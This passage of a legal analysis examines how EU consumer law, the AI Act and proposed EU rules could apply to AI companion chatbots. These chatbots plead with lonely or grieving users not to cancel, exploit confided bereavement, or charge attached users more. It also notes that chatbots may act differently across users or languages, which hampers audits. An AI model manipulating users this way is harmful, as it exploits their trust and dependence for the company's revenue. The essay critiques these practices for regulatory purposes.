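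A companion company could say much the same about affection, since its customers want an affectionate chatbot and know they are buying one. But Sony's customer could also return the laptop for a refund, so the comparison is weaker if the company's chatbot works to stop customers from leaving.

A practice can be common and still fall short of honest market practice. Five of the six apps that De Freitas and colleagues audited sometimes responded manipulatively when users said goodbye, but a court would not have to treat such replies as acceptable. The sixth app produced none, which suggests that a company can do without them. *Addictive Design as an Unfair Commercial Practice* similarly argues that the Directive already prohibits interfaces that use data analysis and people's behavioural traits to prolong use, even though such interfaces are very common online.

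Recital 20 gives codes of conduct a role in applying the Directive and treats mandatory rules for a particular sector as evidence of what diligence requires there. A court would find few such rules for AI companions. Negreiro and Anaç (2026) report in a note for the European Parliament's research service that the EU has no legal framework specifically for AI companions and that very few countries have proposed legislation on them. If companion companies wrote a code, a judge could use it as evidence but would have to bear in mind that the companies had written it themselves.

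A company's own policies can partly fill the gap. If a company publicly promises that its chatbot will never make users feel guilty for leaving, it has described the care that customers may expect. Courts would have to be careful with this evidence, because a company with no policy should not be treated better than one that wrote a good policy and once failed to follow it. They could avoid that result by using the policy as evidence against the company's competitors too, since it shows which precautions a company in this business considered practicable.

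Regulators' guidance can also help, though much of it concerns children. Tech Policy Press' *Intimate Functionality* quotes British government guidance on product safety in education, which warns against systems that imply emotions or try to "cultivate personal relationships with users". *Where Does the KIDS Act Fit in the EU's Digital Rulebook?* (Galissaire, 2026) describes the European Commission's July 2025 guidelines on protecting minors on online platforms. Neither document governs how a company treats adult subscribers. A court might infer from them that the dangers are well known, but it could hardly infer that a companion for adults must avoid personal relationships, since that is what customers pay for.

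### The defence of comfort

User A, the widower, pays for a conversation every evening and knows that the companion is software. He may already have tried a bereavement group and disliked it. Nobody would object if he spent the money on a cat. An authority that treats the comfort he gets from the companion as exploitation seems to assume that he cannot judge what is good for him.

*The Ethical and Legal Complexities of Regulating Companion AI Chatbots* (Teo, Porsdam Mann and Jurcys, 2027) supports this defence. Teo et al. write that most documented interactions with such human-like chatbots have been harmless, and that people can exercise autonomy through them by seeking connection and developing their own identity. They also consider human-likeness essential to the product, because a chatbot without some humanness and trust would offer little companionship.

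A company also could not easily remove a chatbot's apparent human-likeness, because people attribute human qualities to objects without meaning to. Teo and colleagues add that benefits and harms presumably both increase with human-likeness. A rule strict enough to prevent dependence might therefore also take away the relief from loneliness that some experiments have found.

This is a good defence of selling companions and making them warm, but not of everything a company might do to a customer who has chosen one. When A chose to talk about his wife, he was not choosing to let the company use what he said to keep him subscribed.

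Some users probably do want a companion that minds when they leave, because indifference would spoil the illusion, and the company might say so in reply. But it can offer this in conversation and still keep the character out of the cancellation process, where the user is dealing with a business about a contract.

### Profiting from the difficulty of leaving

The case against the company rests on a conflict of interest. Every trader profits from meeting a need, and a dentist does nothing wrong by charging to treat toothache. But a dentist who loosened fillings so that patients had to come back would be exploiting them. A companion company does something similar if it profits by prolonging a user's loneliness or making comfort harder to find elsewhere.

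Teo and colleagues propose the term "intimacy capitalism" for the way firms make money from, shape and potentially exploit intimate relations. They also describe "emulated empathy", in which a chatbot encourages people to talk about themselves and responds with a performance of care. In their view, this can support or undermine users' autonomy.

Emulated empathy is relevant to good faith. People who confide in a friend expect the friend not to use what they say against them, and a company that sells friendship encourages the same expectation. The company exploits that trust if it later uses what a customer confided to resist their decision to cancel.

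This argument works even if the user was not vulnerable at sign-up. Teo and colleagues use the term "emergent vulnerabilities" for weaknesses that arise through continuing interaction and nobody can fully specify beforehand. B's dependence is an example. The company could not have known at the start that B would become dependent, but a careful company would have looked for signs of dependence among its long-term users and changed how its chatbot responded to them.

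The diligence condition is also easier than material distortion to apply to personalised chatbots. To assess distortion, a court has to imagine how an average person would react to words written for one particular user. The court can assess diligence from facts that do not vary between users, namely what the company rewarded its system for and how the company responded to complaints.

A court could usefully ask whether the company would have kept the feature if it had no effect on renewals or spending. A company would probably still want its chatbot to remember users' names, because users like that. It would have little reason to keep a distressed message that appears only when someone cancels. The question is harder to answer for features that both please users and keep them paying.

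### Similar practices on either side of the line

On the anniversary of his wife's death, A's companion might just ask how he is coping, or the company's system might use the same memory to choose that evening for an offer of longer voice calls at a higher price. A may well renew because of the question, but he would be doing so because he valued the companion's kindness. The timing of the offer benefits only the company, since A could consider longer calls just as well a week later, probably with a clearer head.

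The answer is less obvious if every user receives the offer on the first of the month and the anniversary happens to fall on that day. The company has not exploited A's grief. A considerate salesperson who knew about the anniversary would wait, but if a court required the same of the software, the company would have to use sensitive information to decide when not to sell. That seems too much to expect as a general rule.

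Goodbyes can differ just as subtly. "Sleep well, I enjoyed talking to you" is warm and lets the user go. "You're leaving me alone again?" makes the user responsible for relieving distress that the software may not feel. "I'll miss you" falls between the two. Many people would accept it at bedtime as part of the fiction, but it is more troubling when the user is cancelling, because the company gains 20 euros if the user stays. A user who asked for a clingy character has agreed to more of this than one who did not, but agreeing to role-play is different from agreeing to sales pressure.

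A company that notices B's attachment might offer a tapering plan, with fewer messages and a lower price each month, or it might instead raise the price. In a hypothetical example, 1,000 attached users and 1,000 casual users each pay 20 euros a month, so each group brings in 20,000 euros. If the company raises the price to 35 euros and loses 50 attached users and 500 casual users, the attached group brings in 33,250 euros and the casual group 17,500. The higher price increases revenue only from the group that finds it hard to leave, so a company that can tell the groups apart has a reason to charge attached users more.

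Traders may raise prices, and many phone contracts become more expensive after an introductory period. A companion company that announced the later price at sign-up would have a reasonable defence, though B could not have known then how hard leaving would be. The defence is much weaker if the company waited for signs of attachment before raising the price. Good faith may require a company not to take advantage of B's dependence, but it probably does not yet require the company to treat that dependence, for example by offering a tapering plan.

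### Article 14 of the proposed EU KIDS Act

The versions in these examples differ mainly in how the company uses warmth or memory. The Commission drew the line for children partly around the features themselves in the EU KIDS Act, proposed on 17 September 2026. Commissioner Henna Virkkunen said chatbots would no longer be able to act as "human friends" to minors, according to Euractiv's *L'EU Kids Act vise les chatbots IA trop amicaux*.

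According to Roeingh (2026), in *Europe Wants to Regulate AI Friends. But How Do You Curb Dependency?*, Article 14 would apply to AI companions and "general conversational chatbots" that are accessible to minors. Providers would have to avoid features and behaviour that simulate personal relationships in ways "likely to create emotional dependencies". By default, a chatbot could not reuse information from a minor's earlier conversations unless this was necessary for safety. Providers would also have to assess risks before release and monitor them afterwards, although micro and small enterprises would be exempt from the monitoring.

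Further rules would bar providers from switching chatbots on automatically or displaying them prominently inside social networks, video-sharing services and games, and would require them to make opting out easy.

Children's use of general assistants helps explain the wide scope. *What Teenagers' AI Use Reveals About the EU Kids Act* (Galissaire, 2026) reports a YouGov survey of 970 French people aged 11 to 17, in which 14% of the 11- and 12-year-olds who used generative AI said they confided in it. It also notes that the Commission proposed a clear minimum age for social media but took a different approach to chatbots and companions.

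The vulnerable-group test protects people who are already vulnerable. Article 14 would go further in one respect, by applying to design that is likely to make a child dependent in the first place. If B had been 15, Article 14 would have covered the months of affectionate conversation before B became dependent.

The central term is unclear, however. Roeingh notes that a child may find comfort in returning to the same companion without obvious harm. He sees a grey area when the chatbot acts upset at goodbyes, presents itself as irreplaceable or draws the child away from other people. Providers would have to predict when a design was likely to turn attachment into dependence, and the same design may affect a 10-year-old and a 17-year-old differently.

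It is also unclear what counts as simulating a relationship, since a consistently empathetic and agreeable chatbot can feel like a friend without calling itself one. Such behaviour can result from a company's training of its model, and Roeingh says Article 14 does not expressly address training. An authority could answer that "system behaviours" includes behaviour that results from training.

The memory rule is easier to apply but restricts more conduct that is harmless. If C's grandmother had died, the companion could not, by default, use that information later, either to sell C something or to console C. The Commission's reason, in recital 32, is that lasting memory lets a system accumulate sensitive information and reinforce harmful patterns over time.

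Roeingh replies that memory can also protect children. If a child mentions suicidal thoughts one evening, a chatbot that has no record of them the next morning may lack vital context. The safety exception covers that case, but the provider would still have to decide in advance which memories qualify. A remark about being bullied might be a passing complaint or the first sign of something serious.

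Marsh (2026), in *The EU KIDS Act Shows What's Wrong with Europe's Tech Policymaking*, considers the proposal rushed and finds significant shortcomings in its text and the Commission's analysis of its impacts, though he does not oppose limits on children's access to online services. It is therefore risky to treat Article 14 as settled good practice. If the legislature adopted Article 14, a court could use it under recital 20 as evidence of the diligence that companies owe to minors. It would help A and B much less, because a company could argue that the legislature had considered emotional dependence and deliberately left adults to decide for themselves.

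### A "digital professional diligence" standard

In their brief for the DSA Observatory, Albert, Sax and Helberger propose a standard of "digital professional diligence" that would also protect adults. It would bar traders from exploiting digital vulnerability or digital asymmetry, the imbalance of power between a business that controls the system and the person who uses it.

Their reason is that the present law deals with influences on particular decisions, while the harm often comes from how a whole service works, as manipulative and addictive designs wear people down over time. They would also require traders to show that their designs do not exploit these weaknesses.

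The main advantage of the proposed wording for companion chatbots would be that companies could no longer defend a practice by showing that it is common in the industry. If most companion apps raised prices once users became attached, a court applying the present definition might hesitate to call this dishonest by market standards. Under the proposed wording, the court would ask only whether the company was exploiting its users' dependence. Companies would also know that this was the test before any court had ruled.

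Much then depends on the meaning of "exploiting". Online businesses almost always know more than their customers, so nearly any successful design could be said to exploit an asymmetry, including a music service's well-chosen recommendations. Busch and colleagues doubted for similar reasons that authorities could enforce a vague duty of fairness. The present definition is also vague, because "honest market practice" gives a company little guidance on whether its companion chatbot may say "I'll miss you". Another vague phrase would not help much more.

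Another objection is that the change is unnecessary because Article 2(h) already includes good faith. A court could find that a company breaches good faith if it uses what a user has confided about a bereavement to stop them from cancelling. *Addictive Design as an Unfair Commercial Practice* relies on the existing general clause in much the same way. The objection is convincing for the clearest cases, but authorities may be reluctant to spend years testing the less clear ones.

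Businesses have also objected to new duties in general, as Peters (2026) does for the trade association CCIA in *Digital Fairness Act Overlaps With Existing EU Rules*. Three retail associations, whose statement EUbusiness published, want legislators to focus on enforcement and genuine gaps in the law. Both were responding to the whole Digital Fairness Act proposal, which contains many specific rules, and an open-ended duty would worry them more. The legislature could answer part of the objection by adding examples to the new standard, such as timing an offer to coincide with a user's grief or raising a price because a user has become attached.

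The Commission's own proposal relies heavily on specific duties; the EU Internet Law & Policy Blog counts nearly twenty. Article 10(1) is among the broadest. It would prohibit traders from designing or operating online interfaces in ways likely to deceive or manipulate consumers, or otherwise materially distort their behaviour. The wording resembles a rule in the Digital Services Act, which defines an online interface as any software, including apps. If that definition applied here, an authority could challenge the cancellation plea under Article 10. The company would probably answer that the conversation is content, not part of the interface.

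The Next Web (2026) reports that the proposal also includes an off switch for addictive features. B could perhaps use it to stop the goodnight pleas, but someone who struggles to cut down may also struggle to switch off the feature that makes it difficult. An authority would still have to prove a lack of professional diligence for conduct that the specific duties don't cover, which may include a price rise for every long-standing subscriber.

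## Undue influence and other bans on exploiting vulnerability

An authority that cannot show a lack of professional diligence may still be able to show that a companion chatbot company pressured its users. Articles 8 and 9 of the Directive prohibit aggressive practices, probably without requiring proof of a lack of diligence. The AI Act and the proposed Digital Fairness Act contain further prohibitions that might apply to the same cancellation message. Some of them suit A or B better than the vulnerable-group test does.

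### Whether attachment gives a company power

Under Article 8, a practice is aggressive if it uses harassment, coercion or undue influence, is likely to significantly impair the average consumer's freedom of choice or conduct, and so is likely to lead them to a transactional decision they would not otherwise have taken. Of the three, the Directive defines only undue influence, in Article 2(j). The trader must exploit "a position of power in relation to the consumer" to apply pressure in a way that significantly limits the consumer's ability to make an informed decision, but need not use or threaten force.

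In its 2003 proposal for the Directive, the Commission gave an example of undue influence in which a trader offers to reschedule the debt of a consumer in financial difficulty only if the consumer buys another product. The trader clearly has power over the consumer because it can demand the money. B, however, owes the companion company nothing and can delete the app at any time.

But the company controls something B depends on. It decides how the companion speaks, what it remembers and whether it continues to exist, and B cannot get the same companion from a competitor. Article 2(j) does not limit power to debts and contracts. Krook (2025) observes in *Manipulation and the AI Act* that people have typically manipulated one another within close relationships of trust, such as those between therapists and clients or doctors and patients. A therapist usually has no legal hold over a client,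 who can stop coming, yet few people would say the therapist has no power.

Undue influence requires a trader to exploit a position of power by applying pressure, so a court could accept that a company has power over a dependent user without condemning everything the company does with it. A company could object that attachment is the customer's own feeling. If attachment were enough to create power, a football club would have power over supporters who will not switch to a rival when season tickets become more expensive. Perhaps the club does, but sending a price list to every supporter does not obviously apply pressure. A company has much less power over someone who enjoys the companion but could easily stop using it.

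### Pressure in *Orange Polska*

The Court of Justice considered what counts as pressure in *Orange Polska* (C-628/17), decided in June 2019. Customers of the Polish telecoms company ordered a contract online or by telephone, and a courier brought the documents and waited while they decided whether to sign. The Polish competition authority objected that customers could not take their time to study the terms.

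The Court held that this way of concluding contracts was not aggressive in itself, as long as customers had been able to read the terms beforehand. Conduct can be undue influence even if it is otherwise lawful, but it must involve pressure that actively forces the consumer's will. The courier's conduct could be undue influence if it "makes that consumer feel uncomfortable or confuses his thinking" about the decision, and so significantly impairs the consumer's freedom of choice.

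One of the Court's examples closely resembles a companion chatbot's plea. The courier might tell the customer that refusing to sign, or delaying, could lead the courier's employer to give him a bad appraisal. The customer would lose nothing by refusing, so the pressure comes only from sympathy for the courier. If sympathy for a stranger can amount to undue influence, sympathy for a companion of eight months should be able to as well. The example also suggests a broad reading of "position of power", since a courier has little power over a customer in the usual sense.

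A company could reply that the customer has to face the courier, whereas a user can close an app. That difference matters for a single message, but because the courier comes only once, it matters less if the companion makes the same plea each time the user returns.

*Orange Polska* also helps to distinguish a companion's warmth from its pleas. The law does not prohibit an affectionate chatbot in itself, just as it does not prohibit the courier's visit, so the authority has to identify what else the company did. A distressed plea when the user tries to cancel adds pressure, while a message such as "Sleep well" does not.

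Article 8 also suits B because it protects "freedom of choice or conduct". B has difficulty carrying out a decision to cancel, and that phrase describes the difficulty much better than a test of informed decision-making does. The definition of undue influence still refers to an informed decision, but harassment and coercion have no such definition, so an authority could argue that very persistent pleas amount to harassment.

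### Known misfortunes and obstacles to leaving

Article 9 lists factors that a court must consider when deciding whether a trader has used harassment, coercion or undue influence. They include the practice's timing and persistence, so a court could consider that a sales offer came at midnight or, as in the test by DIGILAW Clinique and BEUC, at the most emotional point of a conversation.

Article 9(c) concerns a trader who knows of a "specific misfortune or circumstance of such gravity as to impair the consumer's judgement" and exploits it to influence the consumer's decision about the product. The provision fits a cancellation message that mentions the death of A's wife. The authority would have to show that the company knew about the death, which is more than Article 5(3) requires, but it would not have to place A in a group or show that the message works only on vulnerable people.

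The trader's awareness is a condition of only one of the factors listed in Article 9, so an authority that cannot prove awareness can still rely on the pressure the trader applied. Some lawyers nevertheless conclude from Article 9(c) that a trader exerts undue influence only if it deliberately exploits the consumer's situation. Fabrizio Esposito and Thaís Ferreira reject this in *Addictive Design as an Unfair Commercial Practice*. They point out that the Court in *Orange Polska* did not work through all the listed factors and considered conduct that Article 9 does not mention. But they go too far in arguing that nothing in the Directive's wording refers to the trader's state of mind, since Article 9(c) expressly mentions awareness.

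Article 9(c) should still apply if the company's software used the death to compose the plea, even if no employee read what A wrote. Otherwise a company could avoid a rule that binds every door-to-door seller by automating the sale.

B's dependence could also be a grave circumstance, but the terms "specific" and "impair the consumer's judgement" cause the same difficulties here as in the proposed Article 5(3), which borrows the phrase. The company's awareness might be easier to prove if B had repeatedly told the companion about trying to cut down.

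Under Article 9(d), courts consider "onerous or disproportionate non-contractual barriers" that a trader imposes when a consumer wants to exercise a contractual right, including the right to cancel or switch. The hypothetical company has a cancellation button that works, so one sad message before the final click is probably not onerous, but making B answer five messages before the button appears probably would be. Losing a companion's memories is harder to classify. If A left for a competitor, he would have to tell the new chatbot about his wife from the beginning. That is partly a natural result of changing services, but the company would be imposing a barrier of its own if it prevented A from taking a copy of his conversations.

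### The argument that addictive design is aggressive

The courier in *Orange Polska* applies pressure for a few minutes. Esposito and Ferreira argue that a company can also exert undue influence through features that work gradually. They focus mainly on social media, whose habit-forming interfaces they call "hyper-engaging dark patterns". Their argument has five steps.

1. People respond more strongly to the anticipation of a reward than to the reward itself, so soon after receiving one they start looking for the next.
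2. Platforms turn this into a habit. A notification prompts the user to open the app, the user finds an unpredictable reward, and whatever the user then contributes makes it more worthwhile to return.
3. These features use up attention and weaken self-control, which significantly impairs the user's freedom to decide how often and how long to use the service.
4. Everybody's brain works in roughly this way, so the average consumer is affected as well as the vulnerable one.
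5. Telling people about the mechanism does not protect them from it. The practice is therefore better described as aggressive than as misleading.

A companion chatbot can follow the same pattern. It sends a message in the evening, the user opens the chat, and one reply in ten is unusually tender or comes with a picture. Everything the user confides makes that companion harder to replace. Kirk and colleagues found that some people came to want an AI more while liking it less, which fits the first step rather well.

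The legal scholar Philipp Hacker objects that nobody can be under pressure without noticing it. Esposito and Ferreira answer that a shopper may notice a "limited availability" sign without realising how it influences them. They also argue that the Court of Justice often prefers the more protective of two readings, and that the Directive's drafters meant its concepts to cover practices that did not yet exist. Their answer is convincing for the sign but strained for a video that starts by itself, because the user may feel nothing that would ordinarily be called pressure.

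For companions, the objection matters less when the chatbot begs, because the user can hardly fail to notice. It matters more for the months of affection that made B dependent, since B would probably have said at the time that the companion was kind. Companions also raise a difficulty that social media does not raise in the same form. Notifications and endless feeds deliver other people's posts, whereas a companion's affection is what its users pay for. If affection were undue influence, nobody could lawfully sell a companion. The argument therefore applies much better to particular features, such as rewards timed to bring users back or pleas when they leave, than to the relationship as a whole.

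The fourth step is also open to question. Esposito and Ferreira thought that the public understanding of these designs was clear enough to show a likely effect on the average consumer. But *Compass Banca* now requires the effect to be established in the specific situation, which shared brain chemistry does not do. Their own paper cites a review of research on social media and wellbeing in which about 10–15% of adolescents had negative experiences, a similar share had positive ones, and most experienced negligible effects or none. If companions affect adults as unevenly, the average consumer may be the wrong benchmark, and the authority will want to use the vulnerable-group one instead.

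### Whose reaction counts outside the general clause

Articles 6 to 8 name only the average consumer, so a company can argue that the group benchmarks apply only under the general clause. Article 5(3) uses that clause's phrase "materially distort", while the articles on misleading and aggressive practices have their own tests. The company could also cite *CHS Tour Services*, where the Court refused to add the general clause's diligence condition to Article 6.

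The case for applying Article 5(3) throughout is stronger. Article 5(3) refers to "commercial practices" without restriction, which fits Article 5(4), where misleading and aggressive practices are kinds of unfair practice. *CHS Tour Services* concerned what an authority must prove about the trader, not the choice of consumer. On the narrow reading, an authority could not call a lie misleading if it deceived only people with dementia, because the average consumer would not be deceived. The authority would instead have to prove a lack of professional diligence under the general clause, so the most vulnerable consumers would be harder to protect from lies than everyone else.

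The United Kingdom took the broad view while the Directive still bound it. Under its 2008 regulations, where either group test was met, every reference to the average consumer meant the average member of the group, including in the rules on aggressive practices. In the Czech judgments on advertisements for cures, the courts similarly considered what the average sick person would believe. Neither the regulations nor the judgments bind the Court of Justice, but they show that the broad view is workable.

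In B's case, an authority could ask whether repeated pleas significantly impair the average dependent user's freedom to cancel. If a court rejected this reading, the authority could still rely on the factual context, which Article 8 requires courts to consider. A judge could then assume that the average consumer had been through the same months of conversation as B, but without B's unusual susceptibility.

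### The closest entries on the blacklist

Under Annex I, the authority would not need to make these arguments, because the listed practices are prohibited whatever their effect. The entry closest to a companion's plea bans a trader from explicitly telling a consumer that the trader's job or livelihood is at risk if the consumer does not buy. "If you cancel, they will delete me" makes the same kind of appeal, but a chatbot has no job, and the message does not concern the company's livelihood. A human employee who typed "they'll fire me if you cancel" would be much closer to the entry. A court would have to stretch the entry to cover the chatbot's message, which seems wrong because traders must be able to tell from the list itself what is banned.

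Another entry bans creating the impression that consumers cannot leave the premises until they form a contract. Some of the chatbots that De Freitas and colleagues audited role-played holding the user back, but an app is not premises, and users know they can close it.

The ban on "persistent and unwanted solicitations" by telephone, email or other remote media is more promising. In *StWL* (C-102/20, 2021), the Court applied it to advertisements shown among the messages in people's email inboxes, if they appeared often enough and without consent. The ban could also cover a companion that repeatedly messages a former subscriber to say it misses them, with a link to the payment page. It fits goodnight messages to an existing subscriber less well, because they do not promote a purchase and the company would argue that the user wanted them, at least until the user asked it to stop.

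### The AI Act's bans on manipulation and exploitation

Since February 2025, the EU's AI Act has prohibited two practices similar to those the Directive bans. Article 5(1)(a) covers AI systems that use subliminal, purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques. Article 5(1)(b) covers systems that exploit the vulnerabilities of a person or a specific group due to age, disability or "a specific social or economic situation". Both prohibitions apply only if the system has the objective or effect of materially distorting behaviour in a way that causes, or is reasonably likely to cause, significant harm. Fines can reach €35 million or 7% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher.

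In some respects, Article 5(1)(b) suits personalised chatbots better than the vulnerable-group test does. It protects "a natural person", so an authority can consider B without inventing a group and its average member. It also does not require the practice to affect only vulnerable people. However, it covers different grounds of vulnerability, which do not include credulity.

The Commission's guidelines on these prohibitions, published in February 2025, accept that a social or economic situation can be temporary, as with unemployment or heavy debt, but exclude loneliness because anybody may experience it. Exploiting loneliness may still fall under Article 5(1)(a) if the system uses manipulative techniques. The guidelines are not binding, though a company would certainly cite them. Anybody may also experience grief, so A would probably have to rely on his age, even though the message is effective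 because his wife died. B would need to show a disability, which under the AI Act means a long-term impairment.

Significant harm is the other obstacle. Pappalardo (2025), in *Harmful Manipulation, Deception and Exploitation*, uses it to separate the two laws. The Directive alone applies if a practice only leads a consumer to make a purchase they would not otherwise have made, while the AI Act applies if the practice causes significant harm, which need not be economic. She thinks both may apply where the financial loss is modest but the damage to health is serious. B could be an example. Twenty euros a month is not significant harm, but months of lost sleep and abandoned friendships might be. The authority would have to show that the manipulation caused them, and most studies of heavy chatbot use cannot separate cause from effect.

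The AI Act covers harm that accumulates over time, but Krook doubts that it will prevent the damage a chatbot can do through weeks or years of conversations that each seem insignificant. He also does not expect the Act's transparency rules to help much, because people can become attached to a chatbot they know to be artificial, and some evidence suggests that labelling it as AI increases their trust. Roeingh notes that the legislature did not have relationships with chatbots in mind when it wrote Article 5(1).

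A company might add that nobody "purposefully" manipulated B, since its model learned to plead by itself. Article 5(1)(a) of the AI Act covers techniques that have the effect of distorting behaviour, even if that was not the objective. But "purposefully" still describes the technique, so the objection has some force until the company learns what its model is doing. Under recital 29, common and legitimate commercial practices that comply with the law are not in themselves harmful manipulation, so a ruling that a plea was fair under the Directive would make the plea harder to challenge under the AI Act.

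### Whether a chatbot's words are an "interface"

Article 10(1) of the proposed Digital Fairness Act would ban manipulative online interfaces without requiring significant harm. The Digital Services Act already has a similar rule, but according to the EU Internet Law & Policy Blog, that rule binds only online platforms and excludes practices that the Directive covers. Article 10 would bind every trader with an online interface, including a company whose only product is a companion chatbot.

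A companion's conversation can function as a menu, although a company that wanted it treated as content could argue that, if words were enough, the rule might also cover the script of a film on a streaming service. If a user types "cancel my subscription" and the companion answers with a plea, the plea takes the place of the confirmation button another app would show. A voice-only companion may have no other interface.

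The proposal's blacklist supports this view. It would add ten deceptive designs to Annex I, and the European Commission's draft, which leaked two days before publication, included presenting the refusal of an offer as a wrong choice, which a company can do only with words or pictures. A companion's words are probably best read as part of the interface when the user is making or carrying out a choice about the service, and as content when the user is describing their day. A plea to stay when the user says goodnight falls between the two, because ending a session is a choice about the service but not an obviously economic one. Article 3(3) of the proposal would help the authority here, because it treats continued use as a transactional decision.

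Some of the ten designs could apply to companions without any argument about Article 10(1). The leaked draft listed making cancellation disproportionately harder than signing up, constantly pressing consumers to change a choice they have already made, and sending notifications that wrongly suggest somebody has contacted them. A plea on every screen of the cancellation process would be constant pressure, but a single plea would not. A notification such as "Luna sent you a message", where Luna is the companion, seems misleading only if there is no message to read or if the company has disguised an advertisement as one, because Luna did in a sense send a message and the user knows that Luna is software.

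The Commission could add further designs by delegated act, a faster procedure than amending the law, although Parliament or the Council can object. For example, it might add "using confided information to resist cancellation". Sibony and colleagues welcome this power but think it should extend to the whole blacklist, since unfair practices also develop offline.

The leaked draft also required a clear button for ending a subscription. The button might help B more than any rule about what the companion may say, because B could cancel without telling the companion.

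### An off switch for addictive features

Article 17 covers features that can encourage compulsive or excessive use. Domínguez de Olazábal reports that it lists autoplay, uninterrupted scrolling, engagement streaks and "certain AI interactions". 东方财富网's *欧盟拟向“成瘾设计”开刀* (2026), a Chinese financial site's summary of press reports on the leaked draft, describes the last of these as AI systems that prolong interaction by simulating a personal relationship, which would include most companion chatbots. Companies would generally have to let users switch such features off, but would not have to remove them.

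Domínguez de Olazábal compares this to cookie banners, which leave individuals to deal with a problem companies created. The Commission considered turning attention-maximising features off by default for everyone but rejected the idea, partly because it would disrupt business models and the consumer experience. Among respondents to its consultation who supported EU action on addictive design, 58% preferred to let consumers opt in.

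Her criticism applies especially strongly to companions. People switch off autoplay because it annoys them, but B would have to reject something that feels like affection, possibly while the chatbot argues against it. The proposal may address such arguments through Article 29, an anti-circumvention rule listed by Sibony and colleagues, which would prohibit any conduct that undermines compliance with the new digital rules. A company whose chatbot talked users out of using the off switch would seem to breach it.

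An off switch also suits some features better than others. A company can easily let users turn off evening notifications or emotional goodbyes, but if an app sells only a simulated relationship, it is less clear what would remain after a user turned that off. Requiring the relationship to be off by default would be even stranger, because every customer would have to turn it on before using what they had bought. Opt-in makes more sense for pleas and notifications, because users would still have a companion without them.

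ITIF (2026), a technology policy think tank, objects to the whole category. It says that social media addiction is not a recognised disorder, that the Commission could cite no clinical evidence that the listed features cause addiction, and that "excessive" use could equally describe an engrossing book or television series. The point about diagnosis is fair and a good reason to be cautious about the word "addictive". It is a weaker reason to oppose an off switch, because nobody needs a diagnosis to justify wanting to stop a programme from starting automatically.

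A company that provided the opt-out switch might then claim that its design was fair. Domínguez de Olazábal wants the legislature to make clear that an opt-out is no defence to manipulation. The present wording arguably does this already, since nothing in the descriptions of Articles 10 and 17 suggests that complying with one excuses breaching the other, but a company would have good reason to challenge that reading.

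### The cancellation message under each rule

The table applies each rule to the plea a companion makes when A or B tries to cancel. It assumes that A's message mentions his wife's death, that B is already dependent, and that B receives a plea at every attempt.

| Rule | A, bereaved | B, dependent |
|---|---|---|
| Vulnerable-group test, Article 5(3) | Good if grief counts as an infirmity | Arguable with expert evidence of dependence |
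| Aggressive practice, Articles 8 and 9 | Strong if the company's system knew of the death and used it | Good, because the company has power and the pleas are persistent |
| Present blacklist | No close match | No close match, unless messages continue after B asks them to stop |
| AI Act, Article 5(1)(a) | Weak without significant harm | Possible if B's health has suffered |
| AI Act, Article 5(1)(b) | Weak, since age is not the real cause | Weak, unless the dependence is a disability |
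| Proposed Article 10 | Good if the plea is part of the interface | Good on the same condition, and repeated pressure may be on the new blacklist |
| Proposed Article 17 | Little help against a single message | Helps only if B manages to use the switch |

For A, the rules on aggressive practices look more useful than the vulnerable-group test, because under Article 9(c) the authority can start from one man's loss and the company's use of it. The same is true for B once the pleas begin. No current rule deals well with the earlier months, when the companion was only affectionate and B was becoming dependent on it. The AI Act comes closest, but it applies only if the affection was a manipulative technique and the harm was significant.

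## Proving a case about private conversations

To use any of these rules for A or B, someone has to bring a case and prove what the companion did. The conversations are private, and the company holds most of the records.

### Who can bring a case

Article 11 of the Directive requires member states to let people and organisations with a legitimate interest, including competitors, challenge unfair practices. Each state decides whether these challenges are brought in court, through an administrative authority, or both. In Italy and the Netherlands, public authorities investigate companies and fine them. In Germany, competitors and associations bring most cases in the civil courts. A company whose chatbot lets users leave quietly could therefore sue a rival whose chatbot pleads with them to stay, and would have a commercial reason to do so.

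Consumer organisations can act for many users at once under the Representative Actions Directive (2020/1828), which has applied since June 2023. An approved organisation can ask for an order to stop a practice without naming individual users or proving that they lost money. It can also claim refunds or compensation for them.

Since May 2022, Article 11a has entitled consumers harmed by an unfair practice to compensation and, where relevant, a price reduction or an end to the contract. Member states may set the conditions for these remedies. Suppose B tried to cancel in the eighth month, stayed because of the plea and left six months later. The six extra payments come to 120 euros, and few people would hire a lawyer to recover that.

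B would also have to prove that the plea caused those payments, and statistics may not be enough. In the earlier example with 10,000 subscribers, the plea caused only 150 of the 850 renewals by lonely subscribers, or about 18%, so any one of the 850 would probably have renewed without it. B needs evidence about B's own decision, such as a message from that night telling the companion "I wanted to stop, but I can't do this to you".

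### Orders and fines

Courts and authorities can order a company to stop an unfair practice or prohibit one that is about to begin, and member states must provide a fast procedure for these orders. Courts and authorities may also make the company publish the decision or a correction. For A and B, the most useful order would probably keep the companion silent during cancellation.

Each member state sets its own penalties, but for coordinated action against cross-border infringements, EU law requires the maximum fine to be at least 4% of the company's annual turnover in the countries concerned, or at least €2 million if no turnover figure is available. The European Parliament's *EU consumer protection rules* describes these amounts as part of a reform that also harmonised some criteria for setting penalties. One criterion is how much the company gained from the practice, if the data exist.

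Under an exception in Article 13(3), a member state may, for constitutional reasons, limit these fines to misleading practices, aggressive practices and practices on the blacklist. It must still allow fines for a company that continues a practice after an authority or court has found it unfair. In such a state, a company that breached only the general clause might have to stop the practice but pay no fine the first time. An authority would therefore have a good reason to challenge B's cancellation messages as aggressive, even if the general clause also covered them.

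### Companies based outside the EU

The Directive also binds American companies such as Replika's developer, Luka, when they target consumers in the EU, and a consumer can generally sue such a company in the courts of their own country. Collecting damages or fines is harder, because an Italian fine, for example, is not automatically enforceable in California, and a company with no office or assets in Europe may ignore it.

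The EU's Consumer Protection Cooperation (CPC) Regulation (2017/2394) gives national authorities some leverage. They can have access to a website or app restricted if serious harm to consumers would otherwise continue and nothing else works. A companion chatbot company that depends on European subscribers would probably prefer to negotiate. But the Directive does not require a foreign trader to appoint anyone in the EU to deal with authorities. ECC-Net (2026), a network of offices that help people with cross-border consumer disputes, called for such a requirement in July.

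### Why the conversations are hard to prove

Suppose an authority hears that a companion chatbot makes lonely users feel guilty for leaving. It cannot watch those conversations as it could a television advertisement, so it opens an account and says goodbye. The chatbot replies with a simple good night. On the next attempt the reply is different, because language models usually generate text with some randomness. Neither reply shows what the chatbot says to a particular lonely user.

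An investigator's test account may also fail to trigger the companion's pleas, because a new user who has confided nothing looks different from someone who has talked to it every night for eight months. Goutbeek points out that a model might flatter lonely people while giving balanced answers to people who ask factual questions, or use guilt only in some languages. An investigator who tested only the English version could miss guilt-based messages in Polish.

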